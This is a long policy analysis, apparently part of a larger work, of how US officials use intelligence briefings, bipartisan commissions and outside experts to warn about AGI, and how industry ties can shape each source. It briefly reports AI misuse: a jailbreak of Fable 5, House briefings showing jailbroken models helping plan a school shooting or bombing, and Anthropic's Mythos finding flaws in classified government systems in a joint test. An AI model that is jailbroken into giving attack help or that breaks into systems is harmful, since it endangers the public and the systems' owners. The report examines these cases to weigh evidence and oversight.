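Analysts may also state how confident they are in an estimate, which is separate from how likely the event is. Someone who has flipped a coin a thousand times can say with high confidence that heads has a roughly even chance, while someone who has only seen a photograph of the coin might give the same odds with low confidence. The directive bans analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence because readers confuse them.

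Under these rules, an analyst who thinks there is a 30% chance that an American lab will build AGI by 2030 would write that this is "unlikely". She would say in a separate sentence that she has low confidence in the judgement because it relies on what companies have told her. Many readers would find that reassuring, although a 30% chance of something so consequential is a serious warning. The directive partly addresses this by telling analysts to assess plausible alternatives, particularly when an improbable event could have a large effect. An official who quotes only the word "unlikely", or only the alarming alternative, would mislead people.

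An ombudsman in ODNI, who holds no other post there, hears analysts' complaints about bias or politicisation. Analysts must normally complain within their own agency first. ODNI also reviews samples of finished analysis against the standards and reports the findings to Congress.

All this applies to analytic products, meaning the agencies' own finished assessments. It doesn't bind a senator who repeats what a general told him.

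### AGI in the annual threat assessments

Since 2021 the law has required an annual report on threats to the United States, and ODNI publishes an unclassified version. The *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2025) discusses AI mainly as something that rival governments use. ODNI wrote that China "almost certainly" has a national strategy to displace the United States as the most influential AI power by 2030. On the official scale, that means a 95–99% chance that the strategy exists, not that it will succeed. ODNI also expected the Chinese military to use language models for deception and fake news, and said that Russia was making convincing deepfakes. The China and Russia chapters don't predict AGI or discuss people losing control of AI.

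ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026) has a section on AI, and Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) called the technology a major subtheme of the report. The section comes closest to an AGI warning where it calls it essential that "humans maintain control of the machines" and warns that military and intelligence uses of AI need careful engineering to limit the risk of autonomy before agencies deploy them widely. Most of the rest concerns chips, economic advantage and China, which it calls the most capable competitor.

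The sentence about control is advice, and ODNI attached no probability, date or confidence level to it. The AI section contains no forecast of AGI, but that doesn't mean ODNI judged AGI to be far away. The report mainly covers the coming year and uses information available up to 14 March 2026, some weeks before Anthropic announced Mythos. An official can fairly cite the assessment for the view that people must keep control of AI, but not for a claim that they are about to lose it. She may have read something franker, since ODNI offers policymakers more detail in classified settings, but she couldn't quote it.

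### Warner, Rudd and Mythos

The best-known intelligence claim about AI in 2026 was made aloud at a Banking Committee hearing on 11 June. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said that Anthropic's Mythos had broken into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours. He said he had heard this from General Joshua Rudd, who heads the NSA and the military's Cyber Command. According to International Business Times UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims*, Warner used the claim to argue for a faster process before AI models are released.

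Attributing the claim to Rudd made it much more credible, since the same sentence would have sounded like advertising if Anthropic had said it. Rudd was responsible for protecting classified networks, so he could judge what a model did inside one, which Warner couldn't have done himself. Rudd also served an administration that had blacklisted Anthropic as a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. He seemed to have no reason to flatter the company, so his word resembled a warning against his own interest.

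The claim then lost its context as people repeated it. The Economist quoted Warner on 14 June. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's powerful Mythos AI reportedly breached almost all NSA classified systems* describes how the quotation went viral about a week later and led some readers to conclude that an AI had hacked the NSA. On 21 June Shashank Joshi, the Economist's defence editor, wrote that it would be a mistake to read the line literally. According to Straight Arrow News' *No, the NSA wasn't hacked by AI. Here's what actually happened*, he thought the result must have depended on using Mythos with other tools "under very particular conditions", and regretted leaving out those caveats. TechSpot's *Anthropic's Mythos AI reportedly cracked NSA classified systems in hours* referred to "the Rudd testimony", though Rudd had not testified and had only been quoted by a senator.

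On 23 June an unnamed US official corrected the claim in the Associated Press' *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*. The official said that Mythos had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, but that this did not mean it could exploit them that quickly. A vulnerability is a flaw that might let an intruder in. To break in, the intruder must make the flaw work against a live system, and often has to combine several flaws and avoid detection. The official also narrowed the claim from "almost all of our classified systems" to "certain vulnerabilities" in highly sensitive ones.

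The correction left in place the claim that Mythos had quickly found flaws in some of the government's most sensitive systems. The official also didn't deny that the model, or people using it, could have exploited those flaws later. This more modest finding fits AISI's published results. But the NSA declined to comment, so the public has only an anonymous official's word against a senator's memory of a private conversation.

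### Why a joint test is not an independent one

The official also told the Associated Press that Anthropic had worked with the intelligence agencies on the exercise through Project Glasswing, the company's programme for letting selected organisations use Mythos to find flaws in important software. The company had thus helped to run the test, though people who heard Rudd's name might have assumed that the government had tested the product on its own and been alarmed by it.

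A joint test can still be honest. The agencies owned the systems under attack, so they could check whether a flaw was real, and Anthropic couldn't easily have invented one. But Anthropic supplied the model and ran the programme, and nobody has said publicly how the two sides divided the rest of the work, including who chose the targets. Outsiders also don't know what access Mythos started with, how much human help it had or how many attempts failed. AISI publishes most of these details about its own tests.

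Anthropic and the NSA both had something to gain from an impressive result. Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos finds vulnerabilities in classified US govt systems* (2026) described the company as "IPO-bound", meaning it was about to sell shares to the public. The NSA used Mythos, and an agency that wants to keep a tool has a reason to stress how powerful it is. *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that some of the agency later lost access to the newer version.

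None of this suggests that Warner was helping Anthropic. The company declined to comment on the test. The day after he spoke, the Commerce Department issued the order that led Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide. TechSpot wrote that his claim quickly became the most cited explanation for the order. The official reason was a jailbreak of Fable 5 that Amazon, both an investor in Anthropic and a competitor, had reported to the department. If Warner's claim influenced the order, it hurt the company.

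Warner, Rudd and any Anthropic employee who described the exercise would all be reporting the same test, so listeners should still count the claim only once.

### Officials' briefings and labs' briefings

Congress received classified briefings on AI well before Mythos. About 70 senators attended the second of three planned briefings on 11 July 2023. Defense Daily's *Classified AI Briefing to Senators A 'Candid, Wake Up Call,' Schumer Says* lists the speakers as Avril Haines, the director of national intelligence, Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, whose agency analyses satellite imagery, and Arati Prabhakar, the White House science director. None of them was selling an AI model, but they may not have known much about the most advanced ones, since the government's AI-testing unit didn't exist until later that year. Because the session was classified, outsiders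 can learn from Schumer's phrase that the speakers worried him, but not what they said about AGI, if they discussed it at all.

In April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic themselves gave staff of the House Homeland Security Committee separate classified briefings on their new models' hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* also reports that OpenAI held several more briefings that week with House and Senate committees and one with the White House. Classifying a briefing doesn't make the speaker independent, and it can make exaggeration harder to catch by excluding the rival firms and academics who would spot it quickest.

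On 13 May Anthropic gave members of the same committee a live demonstration of Mythos, in a session that was closed but apparently not classified. A demonstration is better evidence than a speech because the ability to find flaws is hard to fake live, but the company still decides what to demonstrate. According to CyberScoop's *Closed briefing sets stage for House hearing on Anthropic's Mythos*, one presenter came from the Anthropic team that probes its models for dangers and the other from its national security policy team. The committee's top Democrat, Bennie Thompson, and Andy Ogles, the Republican who chairs its cybersecurity subcommittee, couldn't attend. Committee Democrats asked for a classified session as well.

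A committee aide told Government Executive (*House Homeland panel gets a rare look at advanced AI tool*) that the demonstration had reinforced the urgency of getting the most advanced American models to federal agencies. Others who attended said members discussed keeping America's lead in computing power and keeping advanced chips from China. Anthropic would welcome both conclusions, since it sells models to governments and has lobbied for tighter export controls. The committee had its own reasons to reach them. It oversees the civilian cyber defence agency, which reportedly lacked full access to Mythos, and its members worried about China long before they met anyone from Anthropic. But an official who warned about AI after that session would struggle to prove that she had reached her view without the company's influence.

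Rudd's briefings fall in between. By mid-May he had briefed Warner and Tom Cotton, the Intelligence Committee's Republican chairman, on Mythos. As in 2023, a public official gave the briefings, but they were about one company's product, and at least some of what the government knew came from working with that company.

### Evidence that most people cannot see

When officials cite classified evidence, listeners may stop suspecting that a lab is behind the warning and start suspecting that the government is using it to justify a budget, a new power or a decision it has already made. They can't check, because the evidence is secret. With the export order, for example, the government didn't publish the details of its security concern about Fable 5, so people came up with their own explanations, and many settled on Warner's quotation.

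The Iraq estimate is the obvious precedent. Its classified text included caveats, and the State Department's intelligence bureau disputed the claim that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The CIA's public version, released that month, left out many of the caveats. Warner's claim changed in a similar way, although there is no sign that he meant to mislead anyone. In both cases, the uncertainty was clearest in the most restricted version.

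The usual reply is that cleared members of Congress from both parties can check such claims. Warner and Cotton disagree on many issues, so if Rudd had told them something absurd, one of them would have had a motive to object. The leaders of the House Intelligence Committee can ask for the same material. This is a real safeguard, including against a lab's influence, since a Republican chairman has little reason to cover for a company that his party's president has blacklisted.

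But two members who attend the same briefing share a source. They can question the general, but they can't rerun his test, and few have staff who could find flaws in the method. Secrecy rules also make it awkward to contradict a colleague precisely in public. In 2002 members of both parties had access to the Iraq estimate, and Congress still authorised the war. In July 2004, sixteen months after the invasion, a bipartisan Senate Intelligence Committee report found most of the estimate's main judgements overstated or unsupported. A journalist and an anonymous official corrected the public account of Mythos after twelve days, although Cotton had been briefed too.

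Most of that confusion was avoidable. The official's correction did not reveal a technique, a target or a system's name. If it was safe to tell the Associated Press on 23 June that Mythos had found flaws in a joint test, it was probably safe for Warner to say so on 11 June. Before an official uses a secret finding in public, she can ask the agency for a sentence it will stand behind, including who ran the test. Intelligence agencies sometimes speak openly. That same month, as DiMolfetta reported, the Five Eyes, an alliance of the American, British, Canadian, Australian and New Zealand agencies, warned that advanced AI could speed up cyberattacks and cyber defence. That claim is much milder than Warner's, but people without a clearance can dispute it.

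This care will matter more as more of the evidence becomes secret. Trump's June order classified the government's main measurements of cyber ability. In October he put the director of national intelligence in charge of his Super Intelligence Force, so analysts who must keep their work independent of policy now answer to someone who helps make AI policy.

### What came of citing intelligence

Citing intelligence protected Warner from the charge that he served AI companies. The reports that corrected him disputed his account of what Mythos had done but did not accuse him of serving Anthropic, even though the test was partly the company's own. Briefings from the labs offer much less protection, because a critic only has to point out who gave them.

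The most dramatic part of Warner's statement, that Mythos broke into almost all classified systems, did not hold up when checked, and the rest relies on a single anonymous source. Nothing in the AI sections of the threat assessments has failed similarly, but they predict so little about AGI that there is hardly anything to check.

It is harder to say whether intelligence persuaded anyone who was not already giving warnings. Schumer called the 2023 session a wake-up call, but he had helped to organise the series. The Commerce Department acted a day after Warner spoke, giving an official reason unrelated to the classified test. Republicans did sound alarmed in April 2026, after another briefing showed House members how jailbroken models could help someone plan a school shooting or a bombing. August Pfluger of Texas called it "very scary" and said guardrails were needed. Ogles said Congress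 was "light years behind". He was frightened, however, because most of what he had seen was "readily off the shelf".

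## Working through bipartisan commissions

A senator who quotes a secret briefing asks the public to trust one person's account of it. A commission's report instead relies on the judgment of a dozen or more people from both parties, who question witnesses and sign the report together. An official who cites it can say that her warning does not come from only one party.

An official who cites a bipartisan commission's warning about AGI can't rebut the charge that it serves a company as easily as the charge that it serves a party. Both parties choose the commission's members, but those members may still stand to gain from its advice. For example, a commission of six Republicans and six Democrats would be bipartisan even if all twelve owned shares in the same chipmaker.

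### How a commission is built

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which Congress created in 2000, shows how such bodies usually work. The Democratic and Republican leaders of the House and the Senate each choose three of its 12 commissioners, who serve two-year terms, mostly alongside other jobs. A permanent staff does much of the research. According to the USCC's *2025 Report to Congress*, the commission heard 50 witnesses at six public hearings that year, paid outside researchers, and received briefings, some of them classified, from intelligence agencies, the military and others. A Republican and a Democrat co-chair every hearing, commissioner Michael Kuiken explained in the interview *The China Commission's Report*. All 12 commissioners voted for the 2025 report.

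Commissioners who want a unanimous report have good reason to drop whatever the other side won't sign, since a dissent would give one party an excuse to ignore the report. But they have no similar reason to drop a claim that suits an industry both sides like.

Commissioners may also depend on companies for information. In 2025 they visited technology firms and universities in southern California to learn about quantum computing, and their report then urged Congress to provide "significant funding" for it. The visit doesn't prove that the firms shaped this advice, which may be good. But a 12 to 0 vote doesn't correct for any bias in a source that all 12 commissioners share.

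Ethics rules are looser for commissioners than for most officials. The USCC describes itself as a legislative branch entity, so section 208 appears not to apply to its members. Even on an executive-branch commission, a recommendation that the government spend more on AI would be too general for the section to cover.

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 comes closer to requiring disinterested advice. It covers most outside groups that advise the president or federal agencies, and Congress extended it to the USCC. A committee's membership must be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented", and whoever creates the committee must include provisions to keep special interests and those who appoint its members from improperly influencing its advice. Meetings are normally open, and the public can inspect the records.

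The Federal Advisory Committee Act requires a balance of views on a committee, but members may still have interests in its work. Courts judge that balance by the committee's job. In 1983 a federal appeals court rejected a challenge to a panel made up almost entirely of business executives, because President Reagan had set it up to bring business methods into government. In 2020 a judge ruled against a commission on policing whose members all came from law enforcement. If a commission's job is to help the United States lead in AI, a court might well accept a membership made up mostly of AI executives.

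### Eric Schmidt's commission

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in 2018. The senior Republican and Democrat on each of six congressional committees chose one member apiece, and the defense and commerce secretaries chose the other three. Eric Schmidt, who had run Google and still owned a large stake in its parent company, became chairman. The other members included Safra Catz, the chief executive of Oracle; Andy Jassy, who ran Amazon's cloud business; senior AI scientists from Microsoft and Google; and Jason Matheny, then at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. While the commission deliberated, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle were fighting over a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion.

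Nearly everyone involved in the commission sold AI, bought it or wanted the government to buy more. The commission also borrowed staff from the agencies it advised. In NSCAI's *Final Report*, the commission's executive director thanked departments for lending civilian and military staff, and members of Congress for working with the commission to speed up the government's adoption of AI for national security.

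In October 2022 CNBC reported that Schmidt and entities connected to him had made more than 50 investments in AI companies while he was chairman. He made a few directly, and venture funds that he or his family foundation helped finance made the rest. CNBC found no sign that he had broken an ethics rule. The public couldn't see any disclosures he made to the government about his holdings, so readers of the commission's advice couldn't take his investments into account.

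The commission's meetings were private at first too. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, sued in September 2019. The government argued that neither the Freedom of Information Act nor the advisory committee law applied to the commission. That December, Judge Trevor McFadden ruled that the commission was an agency and had to release records on request. In June 2020 he ruled that it also had to open its meetings, which the commissioners had been holding for more than a year. The records included a May 2019 presentation on China's technology industry that described state surveillance as one of the best early markets for AI. The lawsuit gave outsiders a view of the commission's sources but not of its members' finances.

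The final report, published in March 2021, warned that America was not prepared to compete in the AI era. The warning was more about China than AGI. The commissioners wanted Congress to raise civilian spending on AI research to $32 billion a year by 2026. They also opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons, a position that campaigners against such weapons condemned. Congress put a number of their proposals into the annual defence bills. In May 2024 two Democratic and two Republican senators, including Majority Leader Chuck Schumer, endorsed the $32 billion target, although actual spending was far below it.

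Schmidt and several colleagues would probably have gained from much of this advice. But many legislators with no AI shares already wanted to outspend China before the commission met, so nobody can tell from the report whether the members' interests affected its advice. A disinterested commission might have given much the same advice on research spending. It might also have asked harder questions about buying from the companies that the actual members ran, but there is no way to check this.

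### The USCC asks for a Manhattan Project

On 19 November 2024 the USCC put AGI first among its 32 recommendations to Congress, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. The commission asked for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. Under the proposal, Congress would let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The Pentagon would give the project its highest priority rating, which would require suppliers to fill the project's orders before others.

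The commissioners defined AGI as systems that are at least as good as humans across all cognitive domains and would also outdo the sharpest human minds at every task. The first condition is the usual meaning of AGI, while the second is closer to superintelligence. A contractor could meet the first years before the second, so it is unclear when the programme would have succeeded.

The commissioners gave little evidence that China was racing to build AGI. Their 793-page report mentioned AGI only in the few pages that recommended a Manhattan Project-style AGI programme. It generally judged the two countries to be "neck and neck", with the leader varying by technology, according to The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*. That headline attributes to Congress a view that only its advisers had expressed, and this added authority is one reason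 people want a commission's backing. Commissioner Jacob Helberg went further than the report, telling Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI", in a story that ThePrint carried.

Critics found no support for that sentence. China's best-known national AI plan, from 2017, set a goal of leading the world by 2030, but its targets were industrial, such as a core AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan, and it also included commitments to create laws and ethical norms. Critics also found basic mistakes. The commissioners referred to a nonexistent "ChatGPT-3" and called OpenAI a model rather than a company. They recommended investigating safety certificates on Chinese consumer goods and medical devices, but didn't mention the safety of the AGI they wanted to build.

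These objections vary in strength. Someone who confuses the names of OpenAI's products can still be right that AGI would matter enormously, and China's leaders could have changed their minds since 2017 without announcing it. But the claim that China is racing needs evidence, and the commissioners published none, though they could receive classified briefings. The critics' most serious worry was that an American programme might start the race that Helberg said was already under way.

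Critics also objected to the commissioners' ties. Helberg advised the chief executive of Palantir, which sells AI software to the Pentagon. Helberg's husband, Keith Rabois, was a managing director at Khosla Ventures, an early investor in OpenAI. A week earlier, OpenAI had published its own plan, which also asked for more government funding. An outsider could reasonably suspect a conflict of interest, but it is harder to show that this conflict produced the recommendation, because Helberg had one of 12 votes and someone else proposed it.

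Kuiken, a former national security aide to Schumer, told Axios in early 2025 that he had put the idea of a Manhattan Project for AGI to his colleagues. He said openly that the project "has to be contract vehicles with AI companies", noting that the Apollo programme and the original Manhattan Project had also used contractors. Asked about losing control of AGI, he acknowledged risks but said he would rather the American government had the capability than the Chinese one. Randall Schriver, the commission's vice chair, worried more about complacency than about light regulation.

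Kuiken also responded to the complaint about evidence, in effect by rejecting its premise. He had told the other commissioners to assume that China could surprise them at any time, and not to wait for the intelligence agencies to report that it was ahead. This is a reasonable argument for precaution, since a government may want to act before it has proof if coming second would be a disaster. It doesn't support Helberg's claim, though, because taking precautions against something doesn't show that it is happening.

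Later events partly supported both sides. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to the best American ones, and its founder had said that AGI was his goal, so at least one Chinese company was pursuing it. But Chan (2026), a Brookings Institution fellow, told a House committee in April 2026 that AGI was not the goal of Chinese policymakers, who wanted to put AI to use. That contradicts Helberg if he meant the Chinese state, as a call for a government programme implies.

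Congress did not create the Manhattan Project-style programme in 2025. The closest measure it passed was a clause in that December's defence bill ordering the Pentagon to set up a steering committee to study future AI, including AGI. The committee's job includes managing the risks. Helberg had by then left the commission for a senior post at the State Department.

### Where AGI went in 2025 and 2026

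The commission highlighted ten of its 28 recommendations in 2025. Nine are public, and none of those proposes an AGI programme. The one on AI chips would have Chinese customers rent the most advanced chips through the cloud instead of buying them. The tenth is in a classified annex and concerns "advanced technology competition" with China. Because it is classified, outsiders can't tell whether it deals with AGI or hold the commissioners to it.

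The commissioners kept the idea of a national race but applied it to quantum computers. They proposed a "Quantum First" goal for 2030 and wrote that, for the purposes of the recommendation, they presumed that China was racing to build machines that could break codes and was probably hiding its best work. This repeats Kuiken's insurance argument, but here the commissioners stated that they were making a presumption. If they had done the same for AGI in 2024, critics could have disputed the policy without first having to show that the commissioners had no proof.

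The USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a staff paper from March, repeats the earlier definition of AGI but describes a different Chinese strategy. It argues that China's freely available models and its factories strengthen each other, because cheap models spread through factories, logistics and robotics and produce real-world data in return. American labs could keep the best benchmark scores and still lose ground. This is a serious warning about competition that doesn't depend on who reaches AGI first.

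By August, Kuiken was calling a national data strategy the commission's most important recommendation, according to a Reuters story cited by the nationalist Chinese news site 观察者网 in *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷：中国占尽优势，咱也得搞* (2026). The USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) came out on 18 November, with one chapter on data and another on China's attempt to control AI technology "from wafer to weights". Its 30 recommendations include independent security assessments before Chinese open models can serve critical infrastructure, and a certificate from chip exporters that sales to China won't take capacity Americans need. Radio Free Asia's summary of the recommendations, *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), includes none on an AGI programme. The commissioners also judged that China, earlier described as "neck and neck" with the United States, still had much less computing power, mainly because of export controls,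 according to UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* (2026).

The commissioners don't seem to have explained why AGI lost its place. Helberg's departure can't be the whole reason, since Kuiken stayed and became vice chair. Other possible reasons are that the commission changes its subjects every year and that private investors were paying for the American race without a government programme. The staff's own research may have mattered too. Because the 2025 report doesn't give a reason, it's hard to tell whether the commission changed its mind about AGI or moved on to other subjects.

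### Legislators, donors and Trump's task force

Some bipartisan bodies contain only legislators. In February 2024 House leaders set up an AI task force of 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats, led by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Ted Lieu. Its December report made 89 recommendations and favoured an incremental approach that relied on existing regulators. It called for nothing on the scale of the programme the USCC had proposed a month earlier. The task force's members could not have been working for a lab, although AI companies can lobby them and give to their campaigns. The advisory committee law doesn't apply to bodies made up only of legislators.

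Lieu had also wanted an outside commission. The National AI Commission Act, which he introduced in 2023 with the Republican Ken Buck and the Democrat Anna Eshoo, would have had each party choose ten members from industry, labour, civil society and government. The bill did not pass. Its design resembled the NSCAI's, except that executives would have served alongside people with other interests. Such a mix is probably the best that can be achieved on a commission of AI experts.

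A private commission can have some of the authority of an official one without being appointed by Congress. The Atlantic Council's *US leadership in the age of AI* (2026) comes from a commission that the think tank ran from October 2025 to June 2026, with Senator Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, as an honorary co-chair. A reader who sees "commission" and a senator's name could easily mistake the group for an official body.

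The Super Intelligence Force, which President Trump announced on 4 October 2026, is official but not bipartisan. It answers to Trump and his chief of staff, CBS News reported in *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Its leader, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, is a former Wall Street lawyer with no background in the technology industry, according to *Trump names national intelligence chief to lead new White House AI task* (Agence France-Presse, in Khaleej Times, 2026). Never having worked for an AI lab spares him one kind of suspicion, but it also means he must get his facts from others.

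Some of the others have closer ties to the industry. Scott Kupor, one of the vice chairs, was a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, which invests heavily in AI, according to Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*. David Sacks, who needed waivers to make AI policy while he held AI investments, takes part from outside the government, as does former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice. Officials told the Wall Street Journal that the Force would rely mainly on industry to manage AI's risks, according to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*. Clayton said that "the risk of not being first is high."

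The advisory committee law exempts groups made up wholly of federal officials. In 2005 an appeals court ruled in a similar dispute over Vice President Dick Cheney's energy task force, which had consulted oil executives, that outsiders count as members only if they have a vote or a veto. If Sacks and Rice have neither, the Force can probably meet in private and keep its records closed.

The charter of Clayton's task force gives it 120 days, until about the start of February 2027, to report on the risks and opportunities of AI. On 5 November the Justice Department launched a separate task force to work with Clayton's against criminals and foreign states that misuse AI. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) also predicted that the Democratic majorities elected that month would investigate AI companies. A warning about AGI from Clayton would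 be hard to blame on the president's opponents, but a reassuring report would be more open to charges of bias because no Democrat would have signed it.

### What consensus filters out

Agreement between the parties is good evidence that a warning has no partisan motive. If a false alarm helped Democrats and hurt Republicans, Republican commissioners would refuse to sign it. This check fails when both parties have the same reason to sign, and in AI policy they share several. Both want to beat China, welcome data-centre jobs and take donations from technology executives.

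In the earlier example, two camps each independently signed a warning 70% of the time when a danger was real and 30% of the time when it wasn't. Their joint warning had a likelihood ratio of about 5.4, enough to raise a legislator's estimate of the danger from 10% to 38%. Now suppose that half the time some shared interest leads both camps to sign whatever the facts are. They then sign together in about 75% of dangerous situations (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.49) and about 55% of safe ones (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.09). The ratio falls to about 1.4, and the legislator's estimate should rise only from 10% to 13%. The numbers are illustrative, but a shared motive greatly weakens a joint warning even if it operates only half the time, and a legislator can't tell from the signatures alone whether it was present.

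A commission that urges a race to AGI should attract more suspicion than one that urges caution, if the test is who gets paid. The USCC wanted public money to go to the leading AI companies, while safety rules help those companies only indirectly, if at all, by burdening their rivals. But a proposal to pay companies doesn't by itself meet Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture.

In practice, calls for caution have drawn more of the criticism. Sacks and Vance associate capture with regulation, so a proposal to hand out contracts doesn't sound like capture to them. A commissioner who wants to beat China also seems to be serving the country, whoever gets the contract. The complaints about the USCC came largely from people worried about AI safety, who had trouble getting others to listen.

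People's financial interests didn't reliably predict their positions, either. In March 2025 Schmidt argued against a Manhattan Project for AGI in *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper he wrote with Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, and Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety. They thought China would see such a project as a threat and might sabotage it. A critic could point to Schmidt's AI investments, Wang's sales of data to the labs, or the money Hendrycks's centre had received from Open Philanthropy, but at least Schmidt and Wang would have profited from a government race.

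Bipartisan caution has been much milder. The four senators who endorsed the $32 billion target in 2024 also asked committees to define AGI better and to assess how likely and how dangerous it was. Civil society groups on the left were still suspicious, and published a rival report complaining that industry had dominated the senators' forums.

### The charge, the evidence and the votes

The charge of serving industry hurt Schmidt more than it hurt his commission. After CNBC's report, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Pentagon about his conflicts of interest, but by then Congress had already adopted many of the commission's proposals. The charge hardly hurt Helberg, whom Trump nominated to a State Department post within weeks of the AGI recommendation. Bipartisanship carries less weight abroad. Denis Simon, an analyst of Chinese technology, told Reuters that Beijing saw the USCC as a participant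 in policy rather than a neutral fact-finder.

The USCC did worse at checking its claims. Its published evidence never supported the claim that China was racing to AGI, and later testimony and its own staff's work pointed to a different Chinese strategy. Its twelve commissioners, from both parties, did not catch mistakes about ChatGPT and OpenAI that an engineer could have corrected quickly. Members of each party check the other's politics, but few commissioners are chosen for their knowledge of language models. The NSCAI had that expertise because so many of its members came from the companies.

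The NSCAI does better on the third test, since legislators of both parties voted for its proposals and were still citing its spending target three years later. But those legislators had appointed most of its members and were already worried about China, so few of them count as outsiders to the cause. The USCC's proposed AGI programme had the same bipartisan backing, a simpler message and a famous name, but Congress did not take it up and the commission dropped it from its later public advice.

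## Calling unaffiliated experts

To avoid mistakes like the USCC's, legislators need advice from people who understand the technology, and many of those people work for AI companies or used to. Officials who don't want to be accused of serving the companies therefore look for experts outside them.

Strictly defined, an unaffiliated expert has no current pay, equity or grant from an AI lab, or from a funder with a stake in the question. Few of the people who warn Congress about AGI clearly meet that standard. Reporters and legislators usually call an expert independent if no lab employs her today.

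### Degrees of affiliation

Employment is the easiest of an expert's ties to see and to end, but equity can last for years after the job ends. A grant usually goes to the expert's university or nonprofit, so she can truthfully say that no funder pays her, although her institution may need the money again next year. Consulting ties include fees and advisory posts, and in-kind help, such as free use of a model, works in much the same way. Shared outlook is the loosest tie, since experts who read one another's work and take jobs at one another's organisations may come to similar views without being paid to.

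An expert's ties can bias her in opposite directions, so the number of ties is a poor guide to how far to trust her. A witness who holds OpenAI shares and tells senators that OpenAI is reckless is warning against her own interest, while one whose salary depends on a donor who fears AI has a reason to stay worried.

### What ties the witnesses have

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, is probably the expert whom worried officials cite most. Google bought his start-up (Combs, 2025, *Bernie Sanders and 'godfather of AI' warn about unemployment*), and he worked there for a decade. He resigned in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI (Fortune, 2023). He was 75 by then, so he probably gave up less by leaving than a younger researcher would have. He had also invested in Cohere, a Canadian company that builds language models, in 2021. Senators could ask whether he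 still holds shares in Cohere or Google. If he does, his calls to slow down threaten their value, which makes him more credible.

Daniel Kokotajlo's job at OpenAI included forecasting the future of AI. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) says he resigned partly because he had lost confidence in the company's behaviour and partly to speak more freely. When he left in 2024, OpenAI required departing staff to promise not to criticise the company or lose shares they had already earned. He refused to sign, risking about $1.7 million, most of his family's wealth. After Vox exposed the terms, OpenAI dropped them and said it would not cancel anyone's vested equity. It is therefore more accurate to say that he risked his equity than that he gave it up, as people often say. His refusal is still good evidence of sincerity, because he couldn't have known that OpenAI would back down.

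Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic alarmed Congress in September 2026, had also worked at OpenAI. NDTV reported that he left Anthropic before his equity vested. He gave up a likely gain, since the company was preparing to go public. It is unclear whether he kept anything from OpenAI.

Sacrifices like these show that a person believes what he says. They are much weaker evidence that he is right, since he may have picked up a mistaken view from colleagues at the lab.

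Ajeya Cotra has ties to a funder of AI safety research. She now works for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, but she spent most of the previous decade at Open Philanthropy, where she forecast when AI would transform the world and later helped direct grants for AI safety research. Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy for much of that time, is married to Anthropic's president and joined the company in 2025. Common Dreams' *Sanders Sets Briefing on 'Extraordinary Dangers' Posed by Breakneck AI Development* introduced Cotra through warnings she published in 2022 and 2023, but didn't mention that she was working for Open Philanthropy when she wrote them.

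Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, leads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against developing superintelligence. Elon Musk gave it $10 million in 2015. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave it cryptocurrency worth about $665 million on paper in 2021. Jaan Tallinn, the early Anthropic investor, co-founded it. Critics can thus link Tegmark to two competing labs, Anthropic and Musk's xAI, and point out that Musk announced xAI a few months after signing the institute's 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. But a pause would hurt both labs now, and Buterin's gift left the institute less dependent on any annual donor than most groups in the field.

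Paul Ohm, a Georgetown University law professor who testified alongside Kokotajlo in September, appears to come closest to the strict standard. A determined critic could point out that Georgetown also houses CSET, which Open Philanthropy funded, but CSET is a separate part of the university. Ohm can explain who should pay when an AI system causes harm, but he can't describe from experience what happens inside OpenAI.

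### The two Sanders events

Senator Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent from Vermont, has relied on outside experts more visibly than most officials. On 29 April 2026 he held a livestreamed panel at the Capitol with Tegmark and David Krueger of the University of Montreal. Two Chinese scientists, Zeng Yi and Xue Lan, joined by video link. Zeng is dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and Xue, a professor at Tsinghua University, chairs China's national expert committee on AI governance.

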